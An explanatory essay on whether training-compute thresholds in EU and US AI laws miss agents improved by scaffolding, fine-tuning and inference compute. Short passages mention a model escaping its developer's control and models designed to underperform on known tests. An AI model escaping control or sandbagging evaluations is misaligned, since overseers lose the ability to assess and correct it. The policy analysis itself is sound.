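# Training-compute thresholds and AI agents improved by scaffolding, fine-tuning and inference compute

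## Training compute, legal thresholds and what can be added to a model

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest training runs now take more than 10^26 FLOP. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois use a cutoff in training compute, called a compute threshold, to decide which models or developers take on extra safety duties. They use training compute because, for years, models trained with more of it have mostly been more capable, and a more capable model could do more harm.

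People rarely use a model as its first training run left it. They connect it to tools, let it work longer on each problem, or train it a little further for a particular job. These additions can turn a model into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions. Most of them take much less computation than the original training, and some take no training at all. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that companies' turn towards them threatens to undermine laws built around the scale of the first training run. Whether it does depends on how much autonomy the additions give a model and how far below the legal compute threshold that model can start.

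### From a training run to an agent

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for each token that might come next. It computes these probabilities using billions of numbers called parameters, or weights, which start out random and are adjusted during training.

Pre-training is the first stage and has traditionally been by far the largest. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

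Later stages of training deal with that. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, targeted set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. If the examples are the outputs of a stronger model, the method is called distillation, and the weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best when a computer can score the attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the recent gains in coding and mathematics, and describes it as harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, where success is vague or slow to confirm.

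Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. To run the model, a computer passes the text so far through the weights, selects a next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Inference compute is the operations this takes. A user can get better answers by using more of it, for instance by having the model reason at length before it answers, or by generating many attempts and keeping the best.

A model on its own only produces text. A scaffold turns it into an agent by surrounding it with software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Suppose a programmer wants a bug fixed. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a command to open a file, and the scaffold opens the file and adds its contents to the model's input. The model then outputs an edit, followed by a command to run the tests, and the loop continues until the tests pass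 or the budget runs out. The model's weights don't change during this process. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a policy explainer, gives Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw as examples of scaffolds, which many people call harnesses, and adds that the models inside them are "sometimes frontier, sometimes not".

### Estimating the operations

Developers do not always publish their training compute, but it can be estimated with a short calculation. When a token passes through the model, the model multiplies each weight by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum. This takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters.

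Training needs this forward pass and also a backward pass, which works out how far each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass involves two calculations of roughly the same size as the forward one: the first carries the error back through the layers, and the second finds the change to make to each weight. That is another 4N, or 6N per token altogether. Over D training tokens the total is

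C ≈ 6 × N × D

The estimate leaves out some smaller items, mainly the attention mechanism's comparisons between tokens, which become more numerous as the text gets longer.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good worked case because the company published both numbers. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts": each token passes through only a few of its many blocks, so that about 37 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active parameters are the ones that do the arithmetic, so

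6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give about 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

Running the model takes about 74 billion FLOP per token under the 2N rule. An agent that uses ten million tokens on one long job therefore takes about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a four-millionth of the training compute. Total use of the model would match the training compute only after about 44 trillion tokens, three times the number used in training. A company with a very popular product can reach that total. A single user who lets an agent run for days would use far fewer tokens, but may still get far more out of the model than someone who asks it one question.

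### The thresholds in force

The EU has the lower threshold. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk" (Maldonado, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models.

California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both integer and floating-point operations count, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching from one to the other. According to Maldonado, New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal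 bill use the same figure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the three states, confirms that all three have enacted their laws.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, so it falls below the thresholds in all of these laws.

Neither figure marks a known point at which models become dangerous, and Maldonado finds "no strong technical basis" for the definitions. The Biden administration introduced the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado names Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model to cross it.

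In California, a developer that crosses the compute threshold is a frontier developer. It must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. For models below the threshold, the statute only encourages developers to report incidents.

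### What a screen is for

Regulators can use a threshold as an easy first test to decide which models need closer scrutiny, much as doctors use a blood test to decide which patients need a scan. They can defend such a rule on these grounds without believing that operations are dangerous in themselves. They find out what a model can do during the closer scrutiny.

A threshold can produce false positives, which are models above it that pose no unusual risk, and false negatives, which are models below it that do. The developer of a false positive pays for risk frameworks, audits and reports that protect nobody, a cost Maldonado calls "a compliance tax", and regulators spread their attention over more models than they need to. The developer of a false negative has no duty to assess the model or report on it, so the public may not hear of the danger until something has gone wrong.

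False positives are also easier to correct than false negatives. In Europe, a developer whose model is wrongly flagged can present evidence at the second stage to rebut the presumption. A model that the first stage wrongly clears gets no second review. This is a reason to set the screening threshold low when missing a dangerous model would be very harmful, although a lower threshold produces more false positives.

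California's legislators wrote the trade-off into the bill. In one finding, they say they aim to alert the public to risks from "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. In another, they concede that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation. They accepted some false negatives because they judged that there were few for now.

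SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The last two concern what a system does by itself over a series of steps, which depends on the scaffold and the run-time budget as well as the weights. The law therefore uses the size of a model's training run to decide whether the model is covered, even though it defines much of the harm by what agents do.

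### Autonomy and the time horizon

The most widely used measure of autonomy comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a large set of tasks, and takes the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. The agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve for the chance of success against task length, which in its simplest form is

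P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. At t = h the formula gives one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

The name misleads many people. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs; agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR's example is an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

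Horizons have grown quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude Opus 3, in March 2024, at about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, two years later, at about 12 hours. By then METR was running out of long tasks. METR (2026) counted 228 tasks in its suite, only 31 of which take people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR came to label estimates above 16 hours unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The most recent value in press coverage of the update is about a working week, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes that figure from the news site The Information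 and notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Comparisons are therefore safer than absolute values, because such an error shifts both results together when the same model attempts the same tasks with and without some addition.

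Even comparisons of time horizons need care, because the same multiple can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An addition that multiplies a weak agent's horizon by ten may therefore be only a small improvement.

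The tasks are also cleaner than most work because they are self-contained, well specified and, in the original suite, scored by a program. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success on real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for matching models on METR's scale, which were 33 and 41 times longer. METR's own newer tasks give similar evidence. Newsroom America reports that when models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, the staff found none of the results useful. A long horizon is thus good evidence that an agent can carry a checkable technical job through many steps. Such jobs arguably include breaking into a computer system but not running a business.

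METR cannot test a bare model on these tasks, because a model needs a scaffold to act. Its staff try out scaffolds on a small practice set, choose a suitable one, fix spurious failures and check that the agent had enough tokens to work with. Evaluators call this effort elicitation. A time horizon therefore depends on the scaffold and token budget as well as the model. This matters for compute thresholds because the time horizon can rise without any increase in training compute.

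### Putting additions on the same scale

Comparing an addition to a model with a training-compute threshold requires expressing both in the same unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to do this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They call anything that improves a model after its initial training a post-training enhancement, whether or not it changes the weights, and they measure its benefit as a compute-equivalent gain. If an enhancement raises the benchmark score of a model trained with C operations, and a model without the enhancement would need an estimated C' operations of training to reach the same score, the gain is C'/C.

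An enhancement with a gain of 5 would make a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under DeepSeek-V3, perform like an unenhanced model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. A gain of 20 would raise the equivalent to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, still below the American threshold of 10^26, which would take a gain of about 33 to reach. Gains of 5 and 20 are realistic, since most of the enhancements in the survey by Davidson and colleagues had gains above 5 and some had gains above 20. But these equivalents have no legal standing. The model's legal total is still 3 × 10^24 FLOP, plus any operations used for the enhancement that the law in question counts.

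The gain from an enhancement varies enormously by task. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. Extra pre-training tends to improve a model broadly, while an enhancement often helps in one domain, so a model with a gain of 5 on a mathematics test is not as capable overall as a model with five times the training compute.

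The estimates are also rough. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments of their own. Often they could establish only that a small enhanced model had beaten a larger plain one, which gives a lower bound on the gain. They calculated each gain at the model size used in the original research, and it may not carry over to other sizes. For example, prompting a model to reason step by step typically helps large models more than small ones, so it is less useful for raising a small model to the level of one above the compute threshold.

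The definition also assumes that some amount of plain training would have reached the enhanced score. This is reasonable for a mathematics test but may fail for agents. No amount of pre-training lets a model without tools open a file or run a program, so C' may not exist for tasks that consist of such actions. For those tasks, it makes more sense to compare a good scaffold with a basic one, though the size of the gain will depend on how simple the basic scaffold is.

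One also cannot simply multiply the gains from different enhancements. Two enhancements may correct the same mistakes, so that the second adds little to the first, or one may make the other more useful. If three enhancements with a gain of 5 each did multiply, the total gain would be 125, and the model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with almost 4 × 10^26, well above every threshold now in law. If they overlapped entirely, it would perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25. Davidson and colleagues found cases where researchers had combined enhancements to good effect, but left open how much improvement many enhancements can provide together.

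## The case for keeping training compute as the first screen

People who want to keep compute thresholds agree that scaffolding, fine-tuning and inference compute can make a model much more capable. But they argue that regulators still need a quick way to pick out the models worth examining closely, and that training compute does this better than any other measure.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out this view in the most detail. They favour compute for its practical advantages, but concede that it is "only a very crude proxy for risk". More compute does not always make a model more capable, and a more capable model is not always riskier.

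### Why regulators can work with compute

A developer can calculate the training compute before the run starts, from the planned number of parameters and tokens. Most will do so anyway because runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, at 2024 prices. Because the total can be known in advance, regulators can ask for strong cybersecurity while the model is still training. The cloud companies that rent out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or data. Evading the threshold is also hard, because a developer who cuts the compute without finding better methods gets a worse model.

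Capability tests lack most of these advantages. Nobody can run them until a model exists, experts disagree about how to do them, and a developer can design a model to do badly on a known test. A model may also have abilities that evaluators fail to draw out. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only as a first screen, to decide which developers must notify the regulator and evaluate their models, and would base the choice of safety measures on the evaluation results.

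Heim and Koessler would leave the compute spent on additions out of the count. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and many companies fine-tune the same model again and again, so each would have to redo the measurement. The 1% figure is from 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. Regulators would allow for additions when they choose the threshold, by looking at what finished products such as ChatGPT can do. They could also lower the threshold by a factor of ten or so as a buffer against future enhancements. Evaluators would then fine-tune and equip each model before testing it. However, a single good enhancement could use up the buffer, since Heim and Koessler cite gains of 5 to 20 times from Davidson and colleagues.

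*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar but more reluctant conclusion. California's governor commissioned the report, which came out three months before he signed SB 53. It compares possible thresholds by when their values can be determined, how hard they are to measure, and whether outsiders can check them. Compute does fairly well on all three. A model's downstream impact is unknown until after release, and outsiders may be unable to observe the size of its training data. The report also advises against thresholds based on company size, because a small company such as DeepSeek can build a very influential model.

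But they wrote that compute thresholds "should not be used alone", and that if legislators use them at all, they may work best as a first filter. They already listed the shift towards inference compute and the growth of distillation among their weaknesses, and they wanted legislators to be able to change the metric as well as the threshold's value. They pointed to the EU AI Act as a more flexible design. The European Commission can also consider other criteria, such as benchmark results and numbers of users, and a scientific panel can alert it to a risky model that falls below the threshold. The Act can therefore cover such a model, but only if someone identifies it first.

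*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of the existing threshold regimes, found that all of them use training compute and that none attaches any duty to inference.

### Sparing small developers

A high threshold also exempts most of the industry from the law. The libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment while giving the state the information it needs to write better rules later. Compute is a suitable measure because it tracks cost, so a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can usually pay for a risk assessment too. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch every small model that might become a capable agent would bring in start-ups and university laboratories.

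The law will cover more models over time unless its thresholds change. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, which is a reason to raise the thresholds. But Reason Foundation warns that training methods become about twice as efficient every 16 months. At that rate, a developer in four years could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP using about 1.25 × 10^25, which is a reason to lower them. Regulators cannot address both trends by adjusting a compute threshold alone.

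### Does more compute make better agents?

The whole case depends on training compute tracking the capability that matters. For agents, the best available measure of that is the time horizon.

The blog post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares METR's horizons with training compute estimates from Epoch AI, a research group. Across the models in both datasets, ten times more compute went with a horizon about five times longer. The fit was moderate, with compute accounting for 73% of the variation in horizon on a logarithmic scale. For OpenAI's GPT models alone, the factor was 3.2, but that estimate is based on only four data points.

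The title includes "kind of" because most of the models trained with more compute were also newer, and their developers had better methods. Qwen2 72B took about as much compute to train as the older GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. Release date predicted the horizon better than compute did.

A little algebra shows why the correlation can't separate the two causes. Suppose the horizon h depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the methods A, so that

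log h = constant + γ log C + γ log A

where γ is the true effect of compute. If A and C both rise over the years, a plot of log h against log C gives compute the credit for better methods as well, and its slope is steeper than γ. If methods improved as fast as compute grew, the slope would be twice γ. To find γ itself, one needs models that differ in compute but not in methods.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each released in several sizes with nearly the same training methods. Within the families, time horizon rose steadily over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some levelling off at the top. They estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times more compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times longer. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and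 ran METR's tasks on the Llama models less carefully than METR normally does. Even so, their results are better evidence than the blog post's correlation for the claim that compute itself makes agents more capable.

If the horizon rises slowly with training compute, that also supports the case against relying on training compute, because a modest gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning or inference compute can make up for having less of it. DeepSeek-V3's training compute is a thirtieth of the American threshold. With γ at 0.45, a model built with the same methods at the threshold would have a horizon only about 4.7 times longer, so any addition that multiplied DeepSeek-V3's horizon by 4.7 would close the gap.

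The main objection to screening by training compute is that it misses capabilities added later through scaffolding, fine-tuning and inference compute. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises this objection about inference compute, and Hooker, to whom Heim and Koessler respond, doubts more generally that compute tracks risk. Supporters reply that larger models benefit from the same additions, that the additions work best on strong models, and that dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, which gives everyone else some warning.

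### Larger models can use the same additions

Heim and Koessler expect scaffolding, fine-tuning and inference compute to make all models more capable without much changing how they rank. If a better scaffold helps a small model, the developer of a large one can use it too, so the large model stays ahead. They doubt that these methods will let a model "leapfrog" several generations of larger ones.

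On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix, better scaffolding has so far not been enough for an older Claude model to match newer ones. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the tasks depending on the scaffold, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%. But Anthropic had also improved its training methods in the meantime, so the newer models' lead may not be due to compute.

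*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) has a cleaner comparison. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day. The second was trained with about nine times more compute and scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. Ruiloba Portilla also looked at how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the 111,300 that the larger ones needed. (The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which doesn't match its token counts.) By using more tokens, a small model can thus catch up with a large one that uses few, but not with one that uses just as many. The analysis does not cover generating many attempts and keeping the best.

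However, people do not always get the most out of large models. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes an experiment in which stronger models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones. With the best of these scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini beat GPT-5.4 running without one on all four benchmarks. GPT-5.4 might well have regained its lead if it had been given a scaffold too. The reply holds only if developers and evaluators of large models apply the best additions that anyone is using on small ones.

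### A model can be behind and still be dangerous

Even if the ranking of models never changes, it shows only which model is better, not whether the weaker one can do serious harm. The best chess programs run on far more computing power than a phone has, but a program on a cheap phone can still beat the world champion.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which uses chess as one of its examples, compares a leading developer, whose spending on compute grows exponentially, with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and methods. The paper proves that on any measure with an upper limit, such as the success rate on a given task, the gap eventually shrinks to zero. On many measures without a limit, including the time horizon if it keeps growing as a power of compute, the leader's advantage lasts.

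The same improvement can widen the gap between two models' time horizons while narrowing the gap between their success rates on a given task. By METR's formula for the chance of success, with b = 1, a small model with a horizon of 48 minutes would succeed on a one-hour task 44% of the time, and a large model with a horizon of 8 hours would succeed 89% of the time. If both horizons grew tenfold, to 8 hours and 80 hours, the large model's lead in horizon would grow from about 7 hours to 72, but the success rates would be 89% and 99%. If an hour's skilled work is enough to do the damage, the small model would then be nearly as dangerous as the large one.

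Whether the order of models matters therefore depends on what the law is for. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, so a model that stays well behind the frontier is outside the definition however capable it becomes. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths and dollar damage, and those amounts don't rise when a better model comes out. Supporters in California therefore need to make the stronger claim that no model below the threshold, even with the best additions, can do that much harm.

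Limits on what additions can achieve would support that claim, but the evidence for such limits is mixed. Ruiloba Portilla found that on all four benchmarks studied in detail, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. In contrast, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that performance rose with inference compute without reaching a plateau.

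The claim could also hold if better defences kept raising the skill an attacker needs. This is plausible in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the strongest models to find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them. It is less plausible in biology, where a defence may take much longer to build than an attack.

### Do additions work best on strong models?

Heim and Koessler also argue that some enhancements help large models more than small ones. If so, these enhancements would widen the gap between the two, and small models would gain little.

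Some of the evidence supports keeping training compute as the first screen. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learned more from the same number of examples and the same compute, although the advantage levelled off as models grew. AISI found that newer models kept improving on cybersecurity tasks with larger token budgets while older ones gained less, though newer models are not necessarily larger.

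Scaffolds often show the reverse pattern. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares elaborate scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent, a very simple one. Switching from mini-SWE-agent to the elaborate OpenCode raised Qwen3-Max's score by about 6 percentage points, but raised the score of its stronger successor, Qwen3.7-Max, by only 2.67. Models in the middle gained most, because strong models solved many of the tasks with the simple scaffold and the weakest could not make good use of a complicated one. The smaller gains for strong models may partly come from the test itself, since a model that already solves three quarters of the tasks has less room to improve.

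On harder tasks, stronger models may gain more than weaker ones from scaffolding or extra reasoning. Starace (2026) predicted in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, then tested three scaffolds on five models. On the harder questions, the most capable Claude model instead gained the most from the structured scaffolds, though the pattern did not extend to the Google and OpenAI models. Extra reasoning also gave mixed results for the two gpt-oss models. The larger one improved about five times faster per extra token than the smaller one on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller one improved faster on tau2-bench.

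Even a clear advantage for strong models would justify the screen only if models became strong enough to use additions well near the legal threshold. They seem to reach that point well below it. Both gpt-oss models took less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, half the European threshold, and both usually scored higher when they reasoned for longer.

### Early warning from the largest models

The remaining reply applies even if small models become dangerous in time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how better chips and methods make a given level of performance cheaper, which lets more developers reach it, and also let the biggest spenders reach higher levels than before. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. A dangerous ability would therefore probably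 appear first in a model from one of the biggest spenders and spread later. Before it spread, governments could require that developer to report what it had found, and could build defences.

Data on 809 language models support this order of events. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, measured on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Across all the models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in performance. The compute that major developers needed to reach one fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold in about two years. A 50-fold fall from 10^26 FLOP would end at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, below every threshold now in law. Training compute is therefore a good guide to which model will reach a new level of performance first, but not to which models will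 have reached it a few years later.

The warning is useful only if the threshold covers the leading models. Developers must also look for the dangerous ability using good scaffolds and large token budgets, or they will miss it. And the delay must be long enough to act on. Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper open models have often matched expensive ones in less than a year, which is little time to pass a law or develop a vaccine.

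New enhancements can shorten the delay further. A small developer needs time and money to train a better model, but anyone can add a newly published scaffold to a model they already have. If that scaffold is what makes an agent dangerous, agents built on large and small models could become dangerous in the same week. Heim and Koessler recommend repeating evaluations periodically as enhancements improve. This would give an earlier warning only if evaluators try the new methods before they become public.

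## The case that the screen misses capable agents

A model's training-compute figure is fixed when training ends, but people keep improving the model afterwards. An agent built on it next year may therefore do much more than one built on it today, while regulators see the same or nearly the same figure. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord considers what happens to thresholds if developers increase capability by using more compute at run time instead of in training.

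Their argument has three premises and a conclusion, and different evidence bears on each:

| Step in the argument | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|
| How much an agent can do by itself depends on the model and on what people add to it. | Experiments that keep the model fixed and change its tools or scaffold |
| The additions take little training compute, or the legal total leaves them out. | The wording of the laws, and attempts to measure the additions |
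| The additions can carry a smaller model past a level of ability that matters for safety. | Experiments with larger token budgets, fine-tuning and distillation |
| So a threshold on training compute lets some such agents through. | Capable models that fall below the thresholds, and tests of finished agents |

Supporters of compute thresholds already grant that scaffolding, fine-tuning and inference compute matter, and that most of these additions cost little. They disagree with critics about how much the additions can improve a smaller model, and whether the improved model could do serious harm. A single dangerous agent below the threshold would be enough to show that the screen misses capable agents. To justify changing the law, critics also have to show that such agents are common or harmful enough to matter, and that some other test would catch them at a reasonable cost.

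Experiments in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) count against the view that a scaffold only brings out abilities that training put into the model, which would mean that training compute still sets the limit. The researchers trained models to do without a scaffold what other models of the same size did with one. The trained models performed worse, though larger models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also gives a mathematical reason why scaffolds can help. A model that reasons only briefly can take few sequential steps, but a scaffold can call it repeatedly, for instance to search through many possible routes. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory (NL ⊄ TC⁰) is true, such a search can solve problems that the model can't solve with brief reasoning alone.

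### Compute as a guide to risk

Hooker first points to small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best models with under 13 billion parameters rose from an average score of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Hooker makes the same point in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*.

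But these comparisons are of parameter counts, and a model with a twentieth of the parameters takes as much compute to train if it sees twenty times as many tokens. Developers' methods had also improved in the meantime. The comparisons are therefore better evidence that methods improved than that compute is unimportant. Whitfill and colleagues found that more compute gave a longer time horizon among models built with nearly the same methods.

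Hooker is more convincing on what a count of operations leaves out. If a developer trains two models with the same compute but gives only one of them safety training, both have the same total. A user can also give a model knowledge it never saw in training, for example by pasting sensitive biological data into a model that accepts whole books as input. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a similar risk in which a highly autonomous agent with no knowledge of some dangerous biological data could work with a much weaker model that has that knowledge.

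Legislators also need to know where to set the threshold. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, estimate how well a model will predict text. Hooker finds them much less reliable for predicting when a particular ability will appear. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) also highlights this weakness from the later essay. But Hooker acknowledges that code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. This weakens the objection for agents, because some of their most worrying abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, depend heavily on writing code.

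Some later critics claim more than they need to, because models behind the frontier are enough to make their case. *Beyond Training* calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", but Mertens and colleagues found that compute mattered most there.

### Capability bought at run time

Ord offers a rule of thumb for converting inference compute into pre-training compute:

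effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ten times more inference compute is worth about five times more pre-training compute (10^0.7 ≈ 5). In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times its normal inference compute. This is equivalent to training with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. By the same rule, DeepSeek-V3 would match a model at the European threshold with about five times its usual inference compute, and one at the American threshold with about 130 times. These figures are rough, since earlier estimates of the 0.7 multiplier ranged from 0.5 to 1, which would put Ord's example between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

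Hardly anyone could afford to use 10,000 times more inference compute on everything, but people can use that much on a few important tasks, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. Even a 100,000-fold increase on a thousand-token answer comes to only 100 million tokens, and generating them takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

Ord says the rule's main limitation is that it stops working when extra tokens stop helping. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference are worth one of training, which is nearly the same exchange rate, since 1/1.4 is about 0.7. (The post's token counts imply a rate nearer 0.9.) The two disagree about how far a model can go at that rate. Ruiloba Portilla doubts the jump from 10^24 to 10^27 because scores levelled off in every period studied, but also found that newer models could generally use more tokens before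 their scores levelled off.

Ord expects the shift towards inference compute to reduce some dangers. If a model is dangerous only when run with a lot of compute, someone who steals or downloads the weights still has to pay for that compute, and can run fewer copies at once. This protection may not last. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one set of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $10,000 today would cost about $140 in a year.

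Developers can also use inference compute to train a better model. DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. In each game, it searched many possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network would have chosen unaided. DeepMind then trained the network to choose those moves directly, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search, roughly that of a human professional, and 5,185 with search.

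Ord thinks language models might improve in a similar way, by repeatedly reasoning at length and then training on the results. The students in the scaffold experiments fell short of their teachers, but that would not prevent such a loop, because each new model only has to beat the one before it. The gains might still stop quickly, or be limited to fields such as mathematics where a computer can check the answers. Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for the loop are in place, since inference is getting cheaper and models are getting smaller relative to the compute used to train them, but could not tell from public data whether any company is running one.

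Ord expects the inference compute in this loop to count towards the European threshold. The worry is that a company could greatly improve a model in secret before deploying it, because Ord reads the EU AI Act as requiring oversight only once a model is deployed. *Beyond Training* cites a legal analysis that finds instead that the Act covers systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions.

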